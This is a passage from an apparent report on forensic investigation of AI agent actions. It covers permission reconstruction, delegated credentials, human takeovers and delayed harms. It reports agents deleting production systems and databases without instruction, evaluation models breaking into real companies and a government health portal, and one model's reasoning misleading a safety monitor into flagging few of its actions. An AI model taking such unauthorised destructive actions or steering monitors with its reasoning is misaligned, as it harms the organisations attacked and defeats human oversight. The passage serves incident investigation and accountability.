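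Rights can be even more indirect in large systems. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that controls who may open or change files in Google services such as Drive and YouTube. A stored entry may give a whole group access to a folder, and that group may contain other groups. Separate rules add further rights, such as letting anyone who can edit a document also view it. These rights aren't stored as entries, so an investigator who read only the entries would miss them.

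An investigator can rebuild a past permission state in five steps:

1. Find the last reliable copy of the settings from before the action, such as a backup.
2. Apply every later grant, revocation and change of role or group, up to the moment of the action.
3. Use the role definitions and policies that were in force at that moment.
4. List the credentials the agent held, what each one allowed and when it expired.
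5. Compare the result with what the services accepted or refused around that time.

An investigator can look for mistakes by comparing the rebuilt permission settings with the actions that services accepted. If the rebuilt settings gave the agent no delete rights at 10:20, but the storage service accepted a deletion from it at 10:21, either the record of changes is incomplete or the service was using older settings. The investigator can also keep applying the recorded changes up to the present and compare the result with today's settings. A mismatch means a change is missing from the record, but a match is weaker evidence that the record is complete, because someone could have granted a right and later withdrawn it without leaving a record of either change.

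Zanzibar makes this easier by keeping old versions of its entries, so it can check who had access at an earlier time. But it deletes versions older than a limit that each service sets. Pang and colleagues also describe a separate history of changes and periodic copies of all the entries, which could help with older incidents if someone has kept them.

### When a change took effect and when each system learned of it

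A revocation or a new limit may take effect on one date and reach the systems that enforce it on another. Consider a firm that lowers its agent's refund limit from £500 to £100, with effect from 1 March. An administrator enters the change at noon on 4 March. The payment service copies the settings overnight and receives the new limit at 02:00 on 5 March. The agent tries to refund £150 on three occasions:

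| Time of refund | New limit in effect | Permissions system has it | Payment service has it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 15:00 | Yes | No | No | Accepted |
| 4 March, 15:00 | Yes | Yes | No | Accepted |
| 5 March, 15:00 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |

On 3 March, anyone who looked up the limit would have found £500. On 4 March, the correct limit was available, but the payment service had not yet copied it. If the firm kept only the date on which the limit took effect, the refunds made on those two days would look like the same breach. The refund of 3 March would look permitted if the firm kept only the time the limit was entered. Database designers call a record that keeps both times bitemporal.

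### Rights that outlast their withdrawal

Many services, like the storage service in the invented case, check only that an access token is genuine and has not expired. Withdrawing an agent's rights stops it from getting new tokens, but these services still accept the one it already has until that token expires.

Services save time by reusing recent answers about who has access, so revoking a permission may not take effect immediately. This delay can add to the time a token remains valid. If the program that issues tokens reuses each answer for five minutes, and each token lasts fifteen, an agent could still be deleting files almost twenty minutes after losing permission.

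Google designed Zanzibar to answer most requests from a nearby copy of the permissions, which may be slightly out of date. Checking every request against the latest permissions would require messages between distant data centres, which would be slow and would sometimes fail. Using an older copy creates what Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. In one of their examples, Alice removes Bob from a document and then asks Charlie to add new text. If the system checks Bob's access against permissions from before his removal, Bob can read the new text.

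Zanzibar prevents this by preserving the order of events. Its database gives each change a timestamp, and if one change could have influenced another, the earlier one always has the lower timestamp. When Charlie saves the new text, the document's service stores it with a marker called a zookie, which encodes a time after Bob's removal. Any later request to read the text includes the zookie, and Zanzibar must check the request against permissions at least that recent. Zanzibar may still use slightly old permissions for text that has not changed since Bob's removal, so he might be able to read the old version for a little longer. Before someone changes a document's contents, the service can request a check against the latest permissions.

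An investigator can use a zookie to show that a check used permissions no older than a certain time, but not to identify the exact version it used.

### The gap between checking and acting

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. An agent may find that a shared folder is empty and decide to delete it. If a colleague saves a file there before the deletion, the agent deletes the file too.

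*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first dedicated study of this problem in agents. It covered 66 tasks in banking, travel and office work, each of which needed at least two tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong checked the tasks by hand and found 56 in which one call read something that a later call assumed had not changed. A badly timed change could matter in those 56 tasks, but the count does not measure how often such changes happen.

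They also tested three defences, using GPT-4o:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the user's request to discourage such sequences | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Watching for risky pairs of tool calls | Detected 14% of vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans |
| Merging two tool calls into one | Average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

With all three in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three runs out of 66 that could easily be chance. Merging the calls clearly shortened the gap but did not remove it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only one other paper on this problem. That paper showed that ten browser agents had the same weakness, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

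Lilienthal and Hong studied changes to files, messages and other data between an agent's check and its action, but permissions can also change in that time. If a transcript shows that an agent confirmed its delete rights, this establishes only that it had them when it checked. They may also change between the service's own check and the deletion, if the service checks a request on arrival and then queues it.

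### Permission in the storage case

In the storage case, the firm's settings and the storage service disagreed for fourteen minutes, from 10:40 to 10:54. The four candidate histories therefore have different answers:

| Candidate history | Did the firm's settings allow it? | Would the service accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| A: the agent, before the revocation | Yes | Yes |
| B: the agent, after the revocation | No | Yes, until the token expired at 10:54 |
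| C: the engineer, by hand | Yes, under the engineer's own rights | Yes |
| D: the agent's background job, after the takeover | Depends on whose token the job used | Depends on whose token the job used |

If the service accepted a valid token after the firm had withdrawn the rights behind it, the report should say so, because "the agent had permission" and "the agent had no permission" are both misleading. The investigator should also find out whether the agent was notified of the revocation. If it wasn't, it had no reason to stop, and the fault lies mainly in how the service was connected to the firm's permission system.

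Under D, the job's permissions depend on which credential it used. If it used the agent's token, then, as in B, it could not have deleted the folder after 10:54. But the engineer logged in through a shared workspace, and a job still running there might have picked up the engineer's credential. The engineer's rights were still valid, so the service would have accepted a deletion after 10:54, at any time until the size reading at 11:00, even though the engineer never meant a background job to use them. Finding the engineer's credential in a log would therefore not prove C.

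The agent's permission to delete files doesn't establish whether the firm intended it to delete the backups. The firm asked the agent to tidy its storage and gave it delete rights, but may have meant only old duplicates. The surviving part of the transcript should include the instruction, so the firm can check whether it mentioned backups.

### Whose identity did the agent use?

Permissions belong to an identity, so an investigator also has to know who was using it. People often give an agent their own passwords or run it under their own user accounts. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that an agent with a local user's access can impersonate that user, which undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show who took an action so that they can't credibly deny it. If an employee and an agent share an account, the service log will record the agent's actions under the employee's name. Agents can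 also share credentials with each other, as they did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion.

Many tokens and keys are bearer credentials, which any program holding a copy can use, so a valid credential doesn't show who presented it. NIST notes that people often leave these credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an agent may come across them.

Sub-agents make this harder because authority passes down a chain. A user lets an agent act, and the agent passes part of the task and some of the access to a sub-agent. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, lets a program exchange one token for another and distinguishes two kinds of result. With impersonation, the new token names only the user, and the service can't tell the agent from the user. With delegation, it names both. If Priya asks an assistant agent to find a file, and the assistant hands the search to a sub-agent,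 a delegated token could contain:

| Field | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Priya | Whose authority the request relies on |
| Current actor | Search sub-agent | Who is making the request |
| Earlier actor | Assistant agent | Who passed the task on |

Under the standard, services decide access using only the subject and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed only for information. Those earlier actors may matter more to an investigator, who wants to know how the sub-agent got the task. But the token doesn't have to describe that task, and the issuer decides whether each new token carries fewer rights than the last. The earlier actors' names also help only if the service logs them. If it logs only the subject, the record will still show only Priya.

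*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) states that an outside party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the specific actions. The first requirement goes further than RFC 8693, under which an actor could be any program or person. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), proposals of this kind add agent credentials to OAuth 2.0, the common method for letting one program use an account held with another. They make it possible to prove what a person delegated, but it is harder to prove that the person understood what they were delegating.

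Work on standards is still at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, opened a consultation that included questions on how to identify agents, authorise them and audit what they do. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and leaves open whether a practical demonstration will follow.

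The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published RFC 8693, also developed Rich Authorization Requests, which let a program ask for specific rights instead of a broad category. Its Transaction Tokens, still in development, are meant to carry the context of a request through a chain of people and agents, and to reduce the rights at each step. In NIST's view, organisations can already use existing standards to issue short-lived, narrowly limited tokens. Services used by the public are harder to secure, because a company has little control over the agents its customers use and may not be able to tell them from the customers.

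### Two disputed deletions

Two cases from ordinary deployments show how policy, enforcement and intent can differ. In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire's account of the report, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment." A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and that the result was "entirely foreseeable."

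In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls." It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. In a statement quoted by The Stack, Amazon said the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. It also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, according to The Decoder.

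These accounts largely fit together. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the broad role explains why the system let it. If the permissions were broader than expected, the system allowed more than the policy did. Amazon is right that the same role could have let a person or another tool do the same damage. But the role only made the deletion possible, and the settings can't show whether an engineer would have made the same choice. An investigator would also want the role's exact definition on that day and the engineer's instruction to Kiro, neither of which is in the rebuttal.

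Amazon called the newspaper's report of a second incident "entirely false," but an AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. That correction didn't address whether an AI tool had been involved. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon attributed only one of its later outages to an incident involving AI, and blamed user error for that one. Internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss them. An investigator would want the earlier versions of the documents as well as the final ones.

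The accounts of the PocketOS deletion agree more closely, although they come from parties with opposing interests. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026 and names the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said publicly that the agent had deleted the database "entirely on its own initiative" (Euronews, 2026). Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, also says that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

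The token the agent found gave access to everything in the account, across every workspace. Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and a token for only the staging environment would probably have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process made it easy to create a token with more access than the work required. Both parties' accounts indicate that the permissions the system enforced were far wider than those intended.

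Whether policy allowed the deletion is less clear. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it said it had broken. An investigator would need to compare that list with the instructions the agent received before the deletion before relying on it. Even if those instructions prohibited deletion, the token would still have allowed it.

### What better permission records cost

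If each run had its own credential, someone reading a service's log could tell one run from another. The organisation would have to issue, track and cancel many credentials, and every service its agents use would have to accept them. If a background job used the credential of the run that started it, B and D in the storage case would still look the same in the log. A thief could also use a copied credential. A standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession reduces that risk by making a token useless without the secret key it is tied to. It doesn't help if the thief can use the agent's machine, where the key is kept.

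Agents lose access sooner after a revocation if their tokens are short-lived. With fifteen-minute tokens, an agent can keep its access for up to fifteen minutes after it loses its rights, or seven and a half on average if the revocation comes at a random point in the token's life. One-minute tokens reduce the maximum to a minute. But a thousand agents working continuously would then need 60,000 new tokens an hour instead of 4,000, and a short failure of the program that issues them would stop every agent. In the storage case, a one-minute token issued just before the revocation would have expired by 10:41. B would still have been possible, but only for a minute, and a small difference between the two systems' clocks could make it impossible to tell B from A during that minute.

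*Provable Authority* proposes removing most of the remaining delay by checking an agent's authority each time it is used. A service would consult a versioned record of who may do what, confirm its information is recent enough, and only then issue a credential that works once. The proposal also reserves part of any spending limit before the action goes ahead. Otherwise, two agents could both see £500 left in a budget and each spend £400. Under this design, every consequential action would depend on the authority record being available, and the reservation would add work to each one. The check can't establish whether the person who granted the authority had this particular action in mind.

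A service can also log each access decision with the policy version it used, the time of the permission data behind it, and the identities of the user and the agent. This would spare investigators most of the work of reconstructing old settings, but it can take a lot of storage. Google's system handled up to 4.2 million access checks a second during one week in December 2018. Logging checks at that rate, with 200 bytes per decision, would fill about 73 terabytes a day. A firm could log only decisions about consequential actions, but it would have to identify those actions in advance, and it might leave out a harmless-looking file read that gave an agent a token. Either way, it would have to keep old policies for as long as the log so that investigators could look up the rules each version number refers to.

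## Who acted when a person took over partway?

Permissions belong to an account, and a person and an agent may take turns using the same account during one task. A takeover is the moment when the person assumes control of a task that the agent has begun. Suppose an agent schedules a supplier payment, and the money goes to the wrong company:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:30 | The agent schedules the payment for 15:00 |
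| 13:40 | A manager approves it |
| 14:30 | A bookkeeper takes over the task |
| 15:00 | The bank sends the money |

The agent started the payment, the manager approved it, and the bookkeeper was in control when it took effect. To stop it, someone needed the right to cancel it and had to know about it. The bookkeeper may have had that right for half an hour without knowing that a payment was waiting. If the bank's log contains only one entry, at 15:00 under the firm's account, an investigator who knew the time of the takeover could easily blame the bookkeeper.

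### How often people step in

In its 2026 study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic used two sets of data from real use. One was the sample of tool calls described earlier, from agents that its customers had built. The other came from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. It divided these sessions into turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

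| Claude Code users | Newer | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action runs without manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic attributes this to newer users checking each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The two groups may also have differed from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's release in February had averaged about five a day. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so some of the increase may also come from people changing that setting once they discover it.

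Users usually interrupt for reasons other than taking over. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing context or a correction. In 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code, and in another 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. If those 14% count as takeovers, experienced users take over by interrupting in roughly one turn in 80. The estimate is rough because it applies the average mix of reasons to experienced users. It also excludes people who take over after Claude has stopped.

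A typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted under 25 minutes in October 2025 and over 45 minutes by January 2026. An agent can take many actions in that time, and a person who takes over at the end may know about few of them.

In the sample of tool calls, Claude judged that 73% had some human involvement and that 0.8% were irreversible. These are separate averages, so they don't show how many of the irreversible actions had a person's approval. The 73% is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgements, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Some transcripts contain a person's words only because the agent is moderating or analysing them. An investigator who sees a human message in a transcript could make the same mistake.

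### What an approval proves

An approval in a log shows that someone using a particular account accepted a request at a particular time. Whether that person meant to authorise the result depends on what they saw. If the prompt was "Run cleanup.sh?", the approver knew the name of a script but not which folders it would delete. If the prompt had listed the folders, the approval would be much stronger evidence that the approver meant to delete them.

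An investigator needs the exact text of the approval prompt, the request the agent then sent, and the times of both. If someone edited the script after the approval, the approver had accepted a different action from the one the agent took. An approval two seconds after a 60-line command appeared suggests that nobody read the command, unless the approver had already seen a draft.

Vague instructions cause similar problems. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of some code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. But the user may have wanted to delete only the local copies. An investigator could tell from the instruction that the user wanted some branches deleted, but would need other evidence to establish which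 ones.

The approver may also be a program. In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier can block an action without a person reviewing it. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, has a similar classifier and reports that it blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent receives an explanation for each block and can try something narrower. About 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. Many commands never reach the classifier because they are on a list of permitted commands or run in a restricted environment.

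If a log entry records only "approved," it may mean that a person accepted this request, that someone had earlier allowed all requests of this type, or that a classifier let it through. Only the first case allows an investigator to conclude that a person considered the action.

Approval to sign in is similarly limited as evidence. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, users can check the website's address, preview the sign-in form and inspect the live site before they enter a password. A sign-in is therefore good evidence that the user meant to sign in to that site. But ChatGPT can use the login for later tasks until it expires, so the sign-in doesn't show that the user agreed to a purchase the agent made there a week later.

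### When recording stops during human control

Some products deliberately record less while a person is in control. Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, used its own browser to order groceries or fill in forms. It prompted the user to take over to enter passwords and payment details. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), Operator did not collect or take screenshots of what the user entered during a takeover.

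OpenAI later moved these functions into ChatGPT agent, which it has since withdrawn in favour of ChatGPT Work. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the product captured no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. The logs that OpenAI provided to business customers for compliance checks included conversations with the agent but not its individual actions, so an employer who relied on them would have had no list of actions by either the person or the agent.

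This protects passwords, but it also hides whatever else the person does. Suppose an agent puts one printer in a shopping basket and asks the user to pay. The user takes over for two minutes, and the next screenshot shows an order for ten printers. The user may have changed the quantity, or the shop's page may have changed it when it reloaded. The shop's log might show which, but probably not who was using the browser. The agent and the user share a remote browser and a login, so their clicks can look identical in that log.

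OpenAI's current cloud browser uses a secure form that sends credentials straight to the remote browser without showing them to the model. A form like this could protect a password without interrupting the rest of the recording. Software could also record when the person took control and gave it back, without recording anything they typed.

In other products, the person and the agent can use the same browser without a clear handover. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser in which the person and ChatGPT see the same page, and ChatGPT can work across tabs or wait while the person signs in. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome works in the user's own browser and, according to Anthropic, takes screenshots of the active tab when the user opens its side panel. Those screenshots can show that a form was complete at 11:20, but not whether the person or Claude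 filled it in.

### Work that continues after the takeover

Stopping the model doesn't necessarily stop what it has started. Suppose an agent starts a script at 14:00 that renames 5,000 files at a rate of ten a second. A person takes over at 14:03, when the script has renamed 1,800. If nobody stops the script, it renames the other 3,200 while the person is in control. An investigator who assigned each rename to whoever was in control at the time would blame the person for nearly two thirds of them.

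Other unfinished work may be harder to see, such as a sub-agent that is still running, an email waiting to go out, or a request that an outside service has accepted and queued. ChatGPT agent could repeat a finished task every day, week or month. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that work in ChatGPT's newer cloud browser can continue after the user closes the app or switches off the computer, so evidence that the computer was off doesn't show that the agent was idle.

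### How cars record a change of control

Carmakers face a similar problem when a car can drive itself for part of a journey. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for systems that keep a car in its lane for extended periods without input from the driver. Each car must have a recorder that logs changes of control and the reasons for them:

| Event in the car | Reasons the recorder distinguishes | Equivalent for an agent |
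|---|---|---|
| The system switches on | None | The agent starts a task |
| The system switches off | The driver used the off switch, or overrode it by steering, braking or accelerating | A person takes over |
| The system asks the driver to take over | For example, a motorway exit, a system failure or an absent driver | The agent asks for help |
| The system begins a manoeuvre to reduce risk, for example because the driver hasn't responded | None | The agent stops safely |

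Each entry must have a time accurate to within one second. If several events share a time, the record must still show their order. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version in use. The recorder needs protection against tampering. When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest entries first.

The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, which first took effect in January 2021. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group clarified that the recorder's main purposes are to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control. Others may also use the data to decide who is liable.

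Knowing who was in control at the moment of a crash can be misleading. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. The agency's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that, on average, Tesla's Autopilot system gave up control less than one second before the first impact. An investigator who looked only at the moment of impact would often have found the driver in control, even though the driver had almost no time to act.

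The drivers could have acted sooner. Autopilot requires constant supervision, and where video existed, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds. In the 11 crashes with suitable data, no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact, even though the cars recorded every driver's hands on the wheel. But NHTSA points out that a driver's misuse of a system doesn't rule out a defect in it, particularly if the design made the misuse foreseeable.

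In the US, companies must report certain serious crashes even if the automated system switched off just before the crash. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the requirement applies if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. "Engaged" includes an attempt to hand control to the system that the system rejected.

Reports required by a rule can still be inaccurate, however. NHTSA found that under earlier versions of the order, companies had sometimes reported driver assistance as a fully automated system, or the reverse. It has been working with the companies to correct the data.

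Someone investigating an agent could also look back before the takeover, but 30 seconds would often be too short because an agent can schedule a deletion for next week, while a steering command affects the car almost at once. The period examined has to go back to the start of the oldest job or queued request that could still have taken effect.

The comparison also fails because a car has one set of controls and one recorder, while several agents and people can change the same folder at once through different companies' services. The question of who was in control may therefore have no single answer. Stopping safely is also harder for an agent. A car can usually reduce the danger by stopping, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

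### Who wrote the code?

Software developers often take over an agent's work by editing it. Git, a widely used program for tracking changes to code, records an author for each saved set of changes, called a commit. If a developer interrupts an agent and commits its work, Git may record the developer as the author of code that the agent wrote. Some coding agents add a co-author label to the commit's description. The label applies to the whole commit, so it doesn't show which lines the developer changed before saving, and the developer can delete it.

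Later edits obscure the origin further. Suppose an agent writes a line that should refuse a purchase when a customer's balance reaches a limit. By mistake, the line refuses it only when the balance is above the limit:

| Commit | The line afterwards | Name that Git shows for the line |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the line | `if balance > limit: refuse()` | Agent |
| A developer renames a variable | `if total > limit: refuse()` | Developer |
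| A colleague indents the file differently | The same, with more space in front | Colleague |

Git's "blame" command shows who last changed each line, so it names the colleague. With the option to ignore changes in spacing, it names the developer. To find where the mistake came from, an investigator has to go back through earlier versions to the one where the faulty comparison first appears. This may be impossible if the team combined all three commits into one and deleted the originals.

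The origin of the line also shows only who introduced the fault. Another developer may have reviewed and approved the code, and an automated system may have deployed it a month later.

### What to record at a handover

A log of control intervals would make many of these cases easier to reconstruct. Each entry would record which person or agent was directing the task, when their control began and ended, and why it changed. The log must allow overlapping intervals, because a person and an agent may both be active at once. It can omit everything a person types, so it needn't expose passwords.

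Because control intervals don't show what was still running, the software should also make two records at each handover:

- A snapshot of the files, settings or accounts that the task could affect. A listing of files is often enough and is much faster to make than a full copy.
- A list of unfinished work, including background jobs, sub-agents and requests that outside services have accepted but not carried out. For each item, the person taking over can cancel it, let it finish or take responsibility for it, and the log should keep that choice.

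These records take time to make, and people often take over because something is already going wrong. The software should give them control immediately and make the records at the same time, even though the snapshot may then miss a change during the first few seconds. The list can also be incomplete, since an outside service may not show what is in its queue.

If the person, the agent and each background job have separate identities, a service can record which of them made a request. This is straightforward when a firm runs its own services, but harder when an agent uses a person's login on a public website, because the website may offer only one account. The firm then has to compare the website's timestamps with its own log of when the person and the agent each had control, and it can't clearly tell who acted if both were active at the time.

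In the storage case, the firm would most like to distinguish history C, in which the engineer deleted the folder by hand, from D, in which a background job started by the agent deleted it after the takeover. If the firm had kept these records on 3 March, they might have looked like this:

| Record | Under C | Under D |
|---|---|---|
| Control intervals | The engineer takes over at 10:50 | The engineer takes over at 10:50 |
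| Snapshot at 10:50 | The folder is present | The folder is present |
| Unfinished work at 10:50 | There may be none | A job is running that can delete the folder |
| Identity in the storage log | The engineer | The background job |

Neither the control intervals nor the snapshot can separate history C from D. The control intervals are the same under both, but they could help rule out B if they showed that the agent had stopped by 10:50. The snapshot could test the engineer's message that the folder was already gone at the takeover. If the folder is missing from the snapshot, the engineer was right and both C and D are false.

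The list of unfinished work would rule out D if it was complete and included no such job. If it did include one, C would still be possible, because the engineer could have deleted the folder while the job was running. The identity in the storage log would show who or what deleted the folder, provided the job used its own credential rather than the agent's token or the engineer's login. The firm would also have had to copy the log entry before the storage service deleted it in June.

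If D is true, the engineer was in control when the folder disappeared, and could have stopped the job if it was still running when they took over. But they had at most four minutes before the agent's token expired, and without a list of unfinished work they may not have known there was anything to stop.

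## How is a consequence that appears months later traced back?

When the firm in the storage case notices on 14 September that its backup folder is missing, it doesn't know that the folder disappeared on 3 March. If it kept its hourly size readings, it has about 4,700 since that day. An investigator can check the middle reading to see whether the folder was still there, then repeat this in whichever half contains the change. Thirteen checks are enough to find the first reading without the folder, as long as nobody restored the folder and lost it again in between. The investigator can then list the people, agents and programs that had access at that time.

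The search itself is quick, but it works only if the records have lasted as long as the harm stayed hidden.

### Three delays

Months can pass between an action and its investigation for three reasons:

- The harm may take time to occur. A firm may not need a deleted backup until a disk fails five months later.
- People may take time to notice it. If an agent enters the wrong account number for a supplier, the harm begins with the next payment, but nobody may notice until the supplier complains.
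- Those who know may take time to tell the people affected.

The discovery lag is the time between an action and someone learning of its consequence, so it covers the first two delays. More frequent checks can shorten the second, but they can't reveal harm that hasn't happened yet. The third depends on people and procedures, and logs keep expiring during all three.

### Anthropic's search of its old evaluations

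Two well-documented cases came to light because AI companies searched old runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. Neither involved a customer's use of an agent. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four runs hit the same company, so there were three incidents:

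| Model | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran |
| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

Each run was an exercise in which Claude had to break into a simulated machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access. But the environment, built by an outside partner, Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake.

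Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI identified the Hugging Face attackers as its own agents. It found all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations three days later, on 27 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they went undiscovered for three to four months, although the harm occurred during the runs themselves.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything, so waiting for complaints would not have worked. A small random sample would not have worked either, because only six of the 141,006 runs were affected. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

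### Why the first review missed an incident

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January during another evaluation built by the same partner. The first review had relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents look for the relevant material, because there were so many transcripts and Anthropic wanted to disclose incidents quickly. That search missed a whole set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found them only while assembling transcripts for METR.

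The review had never reached the January transcript, so nobody had misread it. The figure of 141,006 therefore counted only the runs that the search had found, and the number at risk was higher. Similarly, OpenAI had found while preparing data for outside investigators that its first selection contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, sub-agents' logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in all, and no others of similar or greater severity.

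The scan found the four known incidents again, but this is only weak evidence that it would catch others. A scan that detected half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the scan. A search for signs of internet access would also miss an agent that caused harm without going online.

The agent's reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer too. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the first three incidents, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model repeatedly claimed in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning helped in the internal research model's incident, which the monitor would probably have missed if the model had not noticed the harm and described it. Someone searching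 old runs should therefore have the reviewer read them with and without the reasoning.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July it considered them closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude had believed its targets were part of the exercise. By September it thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. In September Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which it had not mentioned in July.

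### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Canberra, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), this happened "during internal training and evaluation." IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes more of the statement. The model was experimental, was not intended for release, and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's products. Its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. Unlike Claude in Anthropic's exercises, it had not been asked to attack anything.

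Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November:

| Canberra time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 04:00–05:00 | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails an address that takes security tips from the public |
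| 11 September, 14:12 | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, finds the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |

OpenAI discovered the intrusion within 54 days, then took at least another 29 to tell the agency. Government systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without the company's email.

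OpenAI found it in a still-growing review of old runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, and had told more than 100 organisations about incidents. Few companies could afford such a search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that a company's duty to report an incident begins only once it knows about the incident. A reporting deadline can therefore shorten the third delay, but it gives a company no reason to search its old runs.

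OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its account still changed afterwards. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials in its email of 10 September, but in its statement of 28 September, according to IT-Online, it included credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

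The government also had to revise its account. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister first described the agents' visits to three other government websites as "entirely normal." OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health agency's system and had tried and failed to bypass access controls at a national health institute.

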